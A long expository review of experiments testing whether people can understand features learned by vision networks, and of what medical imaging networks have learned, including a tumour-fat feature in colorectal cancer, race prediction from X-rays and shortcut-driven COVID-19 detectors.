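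Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that synthetic images can mislead. They first showed that a developer could fake these images by adding a small circuit to Inception V1. The circuit contains a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. It passes on the signal from, say, a feather unit when the input is a photograph and from a doughnut unit when the input is synthetic. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but anyone who visualises it sees a doughnut. They did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

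A manufacturer could in principle use this trick to hide a shortcut from a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues think that may rarely be realistic and were more concerned about ordinary networks. They compared how Inception V1 processes a synthetic image for a class, such as "cat", with how it processes photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the network processed the synthetic cat about as differently from cat photographs as it did photographs of unrelated things. The similarity rose only in the last third. They tested one visualisation method on one network, so newer methods might pass the same check.

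Geirhos and colleagues' third argument is mathematical. A synthetic image shows where a unit's response peaks, but knowing a function's peak reveals very little about its other values. Suppose a unit's response rises from 0 to 1 as the amount x of some pattern rises from 0 to 1. Both x¹⁰ and x^0.1 fit that description, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. Someone who knows only the two ends cannot guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, 0.5, which can be wrong by up to half the range. They prove that the same limit applies to neural networks in general unless one knows much more about the function.

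This is a worst case, and the 82% score shows people do learn something from synthetic images. But the same reasoning applies to photographs taken from the extremes of a ranking. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images alongside other methods to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

By 2023, researchers had some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand. A network with more units has less need to pack several features into each one, and networks trained on more data were making more human-like decisions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) by running the forced-choice task on nine networks. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed all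 the quality checks.

The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. Network size and the amount of training data made no practical difference to participants' scores, which were about 80% with natural examples for every network. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

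The 80% score depended on extreme images. The team repeated the task for two networks with the same reference images, but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of the ranking. Scores fell sharply even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile. They fell almost to chance with synthetic references. The units that people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder one.

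This is a serious problem for clinical use. A developer who studies the 20 X-rays that most strongly activate a feature may form a clear idea of what it represents, but that idea may not hold for most patients' X-rays, which will activate the feature less strongly.

### Solving the task by elimination

Participants can also choose correctly without understanding the feature. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) describes trials in which the weak examples included monkeys and one of the two new images was also a monkey. A participant could answer correctly by rejecting the monkey, without knowing what the strong examples had in common.

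Their main aim was to compare single units in the network ResNet-50 with directions across many of its units. The directions came from a dictionary method related to sparse autoencoders. Participants scored 78.8% for units and 83.5% for directions. When the team made it harder to answer by elimination, by choosing weak examples from categories similar to those of the strong ones, the scores were 76.2% and 85.1%. Directions therefore seem easier to recognise than units, though the team thought this control for elimination was only partly successful. It called the task a "loose proxy" for interpretability, since people can group similar images without knowing why they are similar, and usually need practice with feedback to learn a complex pattern.

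*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much elimination contributes. It repeated the task from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 experiment for two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000). These images carry little or no information about the feature, so participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

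The scores published in 2023 were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. Subtracting each network's own baseline reverses the order, since participants scored 23 points above baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above for ViT-B/32.

The reversal depends on the correction used. A standard correction for guessing divides the gain over the baseline by the maximum possible gain, which gives about 57% for both networks (23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32). The original gap was also small, at three points. The control shows that raw scores on this task cannot rank networks this close, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

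### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They used six vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of small patches. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, trained to predict human labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. Researchers are also trying such models on medical images.

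For each model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of features. It then took one photograph from each of 559 categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of it. This produced between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heat maps of where in each photograph it was active. They then did one of two things:

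- In the localisability task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active.
- In the semanticity task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

A click needs a score that is comparable between a feature that is active in one small spot and a feature that is active over half the image. Let p be the percentile of the heat map's value at the clicked point, and m the percentile of the map's mean value, both written as fractions. The score s is:

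s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click at the mean always scores 0.5. If the mean activation is at the 70th percentile (m = 0.7), a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

Clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.40 with m = 0.7 and 0.50 with m = 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not always match random clicking, although Colin and colleagues call the score "chance-anchored". People also probably tend to click on the main object, and the team had chosen features for their importance in classifying that object. A comparison group that clicked without seeing any examples would show how much this habit contributes to the scores.

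The team scored the descriptions on "plausibility" and agreement. For plausibility, it used CLIP to measure how well a description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. Despite its name, this score doesn't measure whether people find a description convincing. Agreement was the similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same feature.

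About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives the scores, with localisability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Learned from | Localisability | Description match | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
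| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, the supervised model closest in size to the foundation models, beat all four of them on localisability, description match and agreement. The localisability result is the least secure, because the heat maps used as the correct answers are estimates. When the team scored the same clicks against maps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The description results held up better, as both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models when the team used whole photographs and when it used each of six alternative scoring models.

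The instability of sparse autoencoders does not seem to explain the gap. The team trained a second autoencoder for each model and found that 50% to 84% of the features reappeared, by a fairly loose criterion. Keeping only those features changed the localisability scores by at most 3.3 points, and the supervised models still scored higher.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localisability and agreement and second to last on description match. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that more confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when people saw natural examples. Confidence may therefore help distinguish correct from incorrect answers about the same model, but it is risky to choose a model because its features feel clear.

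### What makes features easier to understand

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that went with high scores across the six models. The strongest was locality, the extent to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it from the n values in a heat map:

H = (√n − A/B)/(√n − 1)

Here A is the sum of the values and B is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a map with four pixels, H is 1 if all the activity is in one pixel, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally, and 0 if all four do. The formula ignores whether the active pixels are adjacent. The rank correlation between locality and the human scores was 0.91 for localisability, 0.99 for description match and 0.82 for agreement, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order.

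The other property was coarse semantic alignment, which is high if a model groups things into the same broad categories as people, for instance by treating a buffalo as closer to a spider than to grass. Its correlations with the three scores were 0.84 to 0.85 on one dataset and 0.6 to 0.71 on a second, where they were not statistically significant. Agreement with people about finer differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict interpretability. Neither did using the same parts of an image as people do.

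Performance on ordinary tasks did not significantly predict interpretability either. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for ImageNet accuracy, between −0.54 and −0.77 for outlining objects, and close to zero for grouping image regions into objects.

The paper concludes that interpretability and capability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this. A correlation of −0.77 is large, and it missed significance mainly because there were so few models. The small sample also makes it hard to separate the effects of locality and semantic alignment, which may occur together. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested related ideas on individual units and found that neither the local contrast nor the sparseness of a unit's activation maps predicted how well people understood it. DINOv3 is an encouraging case because its training explicitly promotes local features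 and it scored much better than DINOv2 on localisability. Showing that the training objective caused this improvement would require an experiment that changed nothing else.

Both predictors may also work differently in medicine. Some lung diseases change the texture of both lungs, so a feature that tracked them accurately would be spread across both, and people might find it hard to point to. Broad categories help little when every image is a chest X-ray and the diagnosis depends on fine differences.

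### How far the 2026 results apply

The comparison probably favoured the supervised models, which had learned from ImageNet. The team also used ImageNet to train the autoencoders, choose the features and supply the photographs, so ViT-B had learned features for exactly the categories in the test. A foundation model learns about many other things, but the experiment selected only the features that mattered for ImageNet's categories. A test on images that none of the models had trained on would show how much of the gap remains.

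The experiment also covered only the final layer, and mostly models of one size. The layer may matter for some models, since Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that later layers were clearly easier to understand than early ones in the two networks trained with CLIP's method. All the participants were lay people looking at familiar objects. Doctors know more than lay people about what can appear in a scan, so these scores can't predict how well doctors would understand a medical feature.

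Other experiments have repeated the older findings. Zimmermann and colleagues reproduced the advantage of photographs over synthetic images in an online experiment in 2021 and across networks in 2023. Colin and colleagues' 2024 score for units in ResNet-50 (78.8%) was close to the 83% that Zimmermann and colleagues had reported. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2026 experiment. The closest design is in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), where participants named a feature from five images and then predicted its activation in others. It started with 21 participants and covered only two features, bare branches and water, but the task still took 25 minutes on average.

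Many studies ask for opinions, which are easier to collect. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 students whether features were interpretable, and they answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) asked 32 people whether heat maps highlighted a valid part of a named object. The second question has a checkable answer, but neither requires anyone to predict what a feature will do. The confidence scores for DINOv2 are a good reason to be wary of ratings like these.

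### Automated substitutes for human raters

Human experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000 on their 2023 study, and estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet alone would cost around $25,000. Several teams have therefore tried to predict the human results. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), an early attempt, used a measure of image similarity that agreed with people mainly in a network's early layers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically measures how clear a feature's examples are and whether they mix several meanings, and compares these measures with human judgements.

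In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program take the forced-choice task itself. Call the strong and weak reference images E⁺ and E⁻, and the two new images q⁺ and q⁻. The program uses a model of human similarity judgements to calculate s(q, E), the average similarity between a new image and a set of references. It then computes:

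D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

A larger D gives a higher estimated probability of a correct choice, and the unit's score is this probability averaged over 20 trials. These scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The team also used the program to pick the units that people should find easiest and hardest in two networks, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

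The program can also use elimination. If the strong references are uninformative, both new images resemble them equally, so s(q⁺, E⁺) and s(q⁻, E⁺) cancel. The remaining difference, s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻), only measures which new image looks more like the weak examples. The program is a good substitute for people on the forced-choice task, but part of that task doesn't require understanding the feature.

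Across 835 models and more than 70 million units, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. This is much more data than six models can provide, and it suggests a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But elimination makes the task easier for some networks than for others, so the task itself could explain part of the pattern. It remains unclear whether developers must give up some accuracy to get features that people can understand.

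### Features in language models

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an odd-one-out test for language models that also avoids written labels. The participant sees five short passages with certain words marked. Four of them activate a feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. On 56 autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a small model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

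As with images, strong activations were easier, with 78% accuracy on passages from the top tenth of a feature's activations. Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves, so these results are for people who know the field well. The marked words may also have helped, because those in the intruder were chosen at random and could look odd even to someone who hadn't worked out the feature.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, took the same test, and its scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's scores. It found most features harder than people did, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. In *C²R* (2026), three people explained 30 features of the language model Gemma 2 and predicted their activations, as an automatic pipeline does. GPT-5-mini matched their predictions 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between its scores and theirs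 was 0.74.

Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the standard, and accept language models as raters only to the extent that the models' ratings agree with it. Agreement on general text is weak evidence that the ratings would also agree with a radiologist's on features in radiology reports. A developer would need radiologists to rate at least a sample of those features before relying on a language model for the rest.

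## What medical networks have learned and whether doctors can name it

Studies of medical networks have found four kinds of feature:

- signs that doctors already use
- patterns that were new to doctors, but that they could learn from examples
- cues that nobody has fully put into words, although the network's accuracy shows that they exist
- shortcuts, which are often easy to name

One network can contain several of these, so finding a familiar sign in it says little about what else it uses.

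### Autoencoders trained on medical models

Since 2025, several teams have trained sparse autoencoders on medical models, hoping to turn opaque activations into features a doctor could check. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) did this for Mammo-CLIP, a mammography model. It used the activations at each image position separately, so researchers can see where a feature is active. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to a model that handles both medical images and text. In pathology, *EXPOSE* (2026) covers general-purpose models of tissue slides, and *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) covers grading prostate cancer by how the tissue looks.

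Doctors only have time to check a few features, so it matters how few are enough. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten sparse features recovered up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. The autoencoders also reconstructed the model's original activations with an R² of up to 0.941, where 1 is perfect.

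A large language model wrote the descriptions of these features, and the team could use the features to find images from a written query. This is some evidence that the features correspond to clinical language. But a radiologist might describe the same images differently, and automatic labels for features in other models have had unreliable scores.

Counts of features that doctors themselves could name are harder to find. Two older projects did show specialists what their networks had learned, one with generated images and the other with groups of similar tissue samples.

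### Generated images and an expert panel

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, studied eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays, photographs of the front of the eye and photographs of the retina. A heat map can mark the lens of an eye as important, but it doesn't tell a doctor whether the colour, shape or texture mattered. The team therefore generated counterfactual images, which show how an image would look with one attribute changed. The method has four steps:

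1. Train a classifier, and continue only if its AUC is above roughly 0.8.
2. Train an image generator to reproduce the training images while keeping the classifier's output and internal activations the same. This pushes the generator to represent whatever the classifier uses.
3. Raise and lower each of the generator's internal settings in turn, and keep those that change the classifier's prediction most.
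4. Show a panel the same images with one setting turned up and down. A clinical specialist suggests what is visibly changing, and the whole panel, which includes engineers and social scientists, discusses why the change might help the classifier.

The table lists six of the changes that the panel described.

| Prediction | Change that raised it | The panel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes running from the edge of the lens to its centre | Known sign |
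| High systolic blood pressure | Narrower small arteries in the retina | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left ventricle of the heart | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably confounding |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a subtle sign of gland disease |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina | Possibly a quirk of the dataset |

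Patient sex explains the eyeliner finding, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age and the same change also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female. The panel thought developers would have to deal with this before considering the model for use.

Some explanations required knowledge of how the data was collected. Corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea, becomes more common with age. A thicker arcus lowered the prediction of poor blood sugar control, which was surprising because blood sugar control tends to get worse with age. But the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. An ophthalmologist looking only at the images could easily have missed this.

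The panel's names are hypotheses. One ophthalmologist covered the eye images and one radiologist covered the X-rays, so the study doesn't show how often two doctors would choose the same name. A generator can also make changes that the specialist doesn't notice alongside the one they describe. In some cases, the experts could see that an image was changing but could not describe or explain the change. Lang and colleagues mention these cases in their discussion but don't say how many there were, a number that would be especially useful for judging how much of a network doctors can understand.

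Newer generators make more realistic images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports a user study in which eye specialists could hardly tell the generated retinal images from real ones. A panel is therefore less likely to describe a flaw introduced by the generator, but it can still misname a realistic change.

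### A cancer feature that pathologists learned

The best evidence that doctors can learn a new feature from a network comes from colorectal cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a network on slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III disease. They trained it on small patches of tissue from in and around each tumour, paired with how long the patient survived and whether the cancer killed them, without specifying which tissue patterns to look for. On two sets of new patients, its AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 and 0.69.

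The team then tried to predict the network's risk scores from information doctors already record, such as how deep the tumour had grown, whether it had reached the lymph nodes, and its grade. These features explained only 18% of the variation in the scores, so the network had learned a good deal that the usual categories do not capture.

To find out what, the team took a different network, trained to judge how similar two images are, and used it to sort the patches into 200 clusters. It measured how much of each cluster every patient's tumour contained and fitted a regression:

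risk score ≈ c₀ + c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + … + c₂₀₀q₂₀₀

Here q₁ is the amount of the first cluster and c₁ is its fitted effect on the score. All 200 clusters together explained 73% of the variation in one set of patients and 80% in the other, and ten of them explained 57% and 61%. Three pathologists reviewed sample patches from those ten clusters and described all ten. Studies rarely count how many learned patterns doctors can put into words. However, the samples were the most typical patches of each cluster, which are probably the easiest to describe.

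Most of the descriptions used ordinary pathology terms, such as "low-grade tumor with tubule formation", but one began with "out of focus regions". Patients with more patches from the cluster it described tended to have lower risk scores, though the association was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of patients. The patches also showed mostly low-grade tumour, which may explain the lower scores, but a developer would want to check that the network was not responding to blur.

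The highest-scoring cluster, which Wulczyn and colleagues called the tumour adipose feature, showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster and 1.03 for tumour cells invading blood or lymph vessels, a warning sign pathologists already know. The amount of this feature alone predicted five-year outcomes with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, close to those of the full network.

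Five people then judged whether each of 200 patches contained the feature. Half did, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three other participants between 90.0% and 95.5%. People could evidently learn to recognize the feature quickly, and training in pathology gave no visible advantage.

Recognising the feature in a patch is easier than scoring a whole case under a microscope. In 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, had two pathologists score whole cases from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy. The pathologists first studied and discussed example patches and practised on archived cases. They then independently scored the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places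 or widespread, without knowing the patients' outcomes.

The pathologists agreed on the exact category in 72% of cases and on whether the feature was widespread in 90%. The kappa for widespread cases, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69. This is good for a feature they had just learned, since published kappas for vessel invasion on the same kind of stained slide are only 0.23 to 0.28.

The link to survival was weaker but still present. The study used hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups over time, with 1 meaning no difference. All figures below are adjusted for cancer stage.

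| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature in several places or widespread, against less | 1.55 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25) | 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) |
| Widespread, against absent | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

The first comparison, the team's prespecified primary analysis, did not reach statistical significance for death from the cancer (p = 0.07). Only 36 patients died of the cancer, so the estimates are imprecise. Patients with the feature in one or several places did no worse than patients without it, so the extra risk seems to come from cases where the feature was widespread.

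Other pathologists had independently found a very similar pattern by eye. They call it SARIFA, and it requires tumour cells to touch fat directly, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 published patches of the tumour adipose feature and found SARIFA in 66.9% of them, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of the 125 comparison patches showed it. Among 138 patients without SARIFA, those with the tumour adipose feature did not have significantly worse outcomes. Direct contact may therefore be what matters for outcomes, though 138 patients is a small sample for ruling out an effect. The network's feature may have pointed doctors to a real pattern without matching its exact boundaries.

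This makes the feature seem less strange than it first did, and more credible. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covered more than 4,000 patients in four groups, also supports it, finding that tumours rated as high-risk by deep learning were more often in direct contact with fat.

The argument is incomplete because the clusters came from the image-similarity network and are not features of the risk network. They predict the risk network's scores well, but nobody in these studies edited the fat out of a patch to see whether the score fell.

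### Sex from photographs of the retina

Networks can also predict things that doctors cannot see in an image. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. A network that Poplin and colleagues trained on nearly 1.8 million images predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97.

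Attempts to locate the cue have produced different answers. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reviews two of them. Korot and colleagues' network, with an AUC of 0.93, relied heavily on the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. Munk and colleagues' network, with an AUC of 0.80 on retinal photographs, relied on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Both findings could be true, because the networks learned from different data. Neither finding shows how the fovea or the optic disc differs between men and women.

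Another approach starts with features people can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school students* describes earlier work that combined the paths of retinal vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. In young adults, a simple statistical model used these measurements to predict sex with an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

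So people can name some of the difference between the sexes, but not enough to match the networks. This comparison is rough because the studies used different populations. In Lang and colleagues' study, the classifier associated more visible choroidal vessels with men, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in that dataset. If so, some of what looks like an undiscovered sex difference comes from the sample.

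### Race from X-rays

The most thorough search for an unknown cue concerns race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The AUCs were between 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the same datasets, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when a network was tested on a different dataset. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. Radiologists generally believe the task is nearly impossible for people.

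The team first tried to predict race without images, then removed or damaged different parts of the X-rays.

| What the model had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-rays at a resolution of 160 by 160 or higher | Above 0.95 |
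| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-rays with the regions marked by heat maps covered | 0.67 or higher |

The team filtered out the coarse structure of the images until its own radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays, and networks trained on the filtered images still performed well. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They did better than chance even at a resolution of 4 by 4, which leaves 16 grey squares.

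Differences in disease between groups are not the main explanation, since the AUC was about 0.94 among patients with no recorded findings. However, it dropped to 0.75 when the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases. Disease may therefore contribute, although balancing the data may also have left the network fewer images to learn from. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

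Researchers have since explained part of the effect. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the cue lies in the grey values rather than the anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that the distribution of grey values is enough to identify race, even with all structure removed, which would fit the 4 by 4 result. It also reports that the patient's position during the X-ray is a major contributor. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced part of the effect to how the images were taken, and found that reducing the influence of these factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias.

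Anatomical explanations are less certain. Lang and colleagues' generator produced more conspicuous bones, less upper lung volume and lower collarbones for Black patients. The panel thought the lung and collarbone changes were likely confounders, and it had expected the collarbones to move the other way. It also cautioned against interpreting the bone changes as biological, because race is a social category and bone density can reflect environment. Bone cannot be essential, since clipping the brightest areas hardly affected Gichoya and colleagues' results.

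*RadDiff* (2026) used language to describe differences between X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled as White or Asian, and attributed race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. These descriptions show how the two groups differ, but the classifier may not have used those differences. The cue may be easier to locate in other types of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in artificial intelligence–based cine cardiac magnetic resonance segmentation* cropped heart MRI scans tightly around the heart, and the accuracy of race prediction fell almost to chance, so most of the information had come from elsewhere in the image.

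Networks most likely predict race from X-rays using many weak cues spread across the image, several of which relate to how and where staff took it. That would explain why no single filter or mask removed the signal. But differences in how and where staff took the images are unlikely to explain everything, because networks trained on images from one type of machine or one hospital location could still predict race. No one has yet described the cues in a way that would let a radiologist match a network's predictions.

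A network that can learn race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues thought that diagnostic models appeared to use race, citing earlier evidence that such models perform worse for some groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes contrary evidence that networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. Developers would need to test each diagnostic model, and they can measure its errors in each group even if nobody can name the cue.

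### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the image

In 2020, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks of this kind and tested what they had learned. In the training data, the 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the label perfectly.

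The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data likewise did worse on images from the original sources, even though their positive and negative training images all came from one region. Simpler networks did no better.

To find the cues, the team trained two image generators. One turned negative X-rays into images that looked like they came from the positive set, and the other did the opposite. Each also had to be able to undo the other's changes, which discouraged unnecessary alterations. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of the disease. But they also changed the brightness at the edges of the image and the side markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side.

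These generators had learned how the two sets of images differed, so their pictures alone could not show what the classifier used. DeGrave and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they gave the generated images to the classifiers, which reliably changed their answers. Second, they edited individual X-rays by hand:

- Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280.
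- Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

Both edits had a much larger effect than nearly all of up to 1,000 random patches of the same size. This comparison is far stronger evidence than a panel's opinion because it tests a named cue directly on the classifier. The team interpreted the images itself, whereas Lang and colleagues used a separate expert panel. A side marker is easy to recognise, but a subtler cue might have needed a radiologist or someone who knew how each hospital took its X-rays.

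Testing at another hospital would not have caught every problem. The networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both new and old hospitals. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it to predict the disease and still pass the external test. The team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

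Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* trained networks to look for particular shortcuts and found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Even a dataset that passes this check can create shortcuts when developers combine it with others. One of the three curated datasets supplied the positive Spanish X-rays in DeGrave and colleagues' study, where pairing them with negative images from another collection created shortcuts.

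### How far networks see what doctors see

Most of these networks had probably learned some of the signs doctors use, but there is little reason to think any had learned only those. Even the generators trained on COVID-19 data changed the lungs as well as the side markers. A developer who sees an enlarged heart in a counterfactual image can be reassured about that feature but should still look for others.

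The colorectal cancer study gives the best estimate of how much doctors could describe, though only for one network. Standard clinical categories explained 18% of the variation in the network's scores, and ten patterns that pathologists could describe explained about 60%. With all 200 clusters, 20% to 27% remained unexplained. Nobody has comparable estimates for most medical networks, and published examples probably overstate how much doctors can name, because features with clear descriptions make better illustrations for a paper.

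To count fairly how many features doctors can name, researchers would select the features that most affect a network's output before anyone looks at them, ask several doctors to describe each one, and test whether other doctors could use the descriptions on new patients. The tumour adipose feature has come closest to passing such a test. Pathologists took time to learn it, whereas anyone can recognise eyeliner or a letter in the corner of an X-ray, so how easily people can name a feature is a poor guide to its medical value.

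## How features combine into a prediction, and models built from named concepts

Even if doctors could name every feature in a network, they would still need to know how the network combines them. Suppose a hospital records 46 facts about each patient. These facts form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, and a neural network can use any of them. For example, a fever might raise the predicted risk only in an old patient with low blood pressure. Nobody could check all of these combinations, and the network contains no list of them.

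Some researchers therefore build models that allow only simple relations. Others trace the relations inside a finished network, or make a network compute its answer from concepts that people named in advance.

### Additive models and the pneumonia case

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. They used an additive model with pairwise terms:

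log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j. Training sets the shape of each function fⱼ, which people can read from a graph. Each fᵢⱼ depends on two features together and can be shown on a heat map. No term involves three or more features. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

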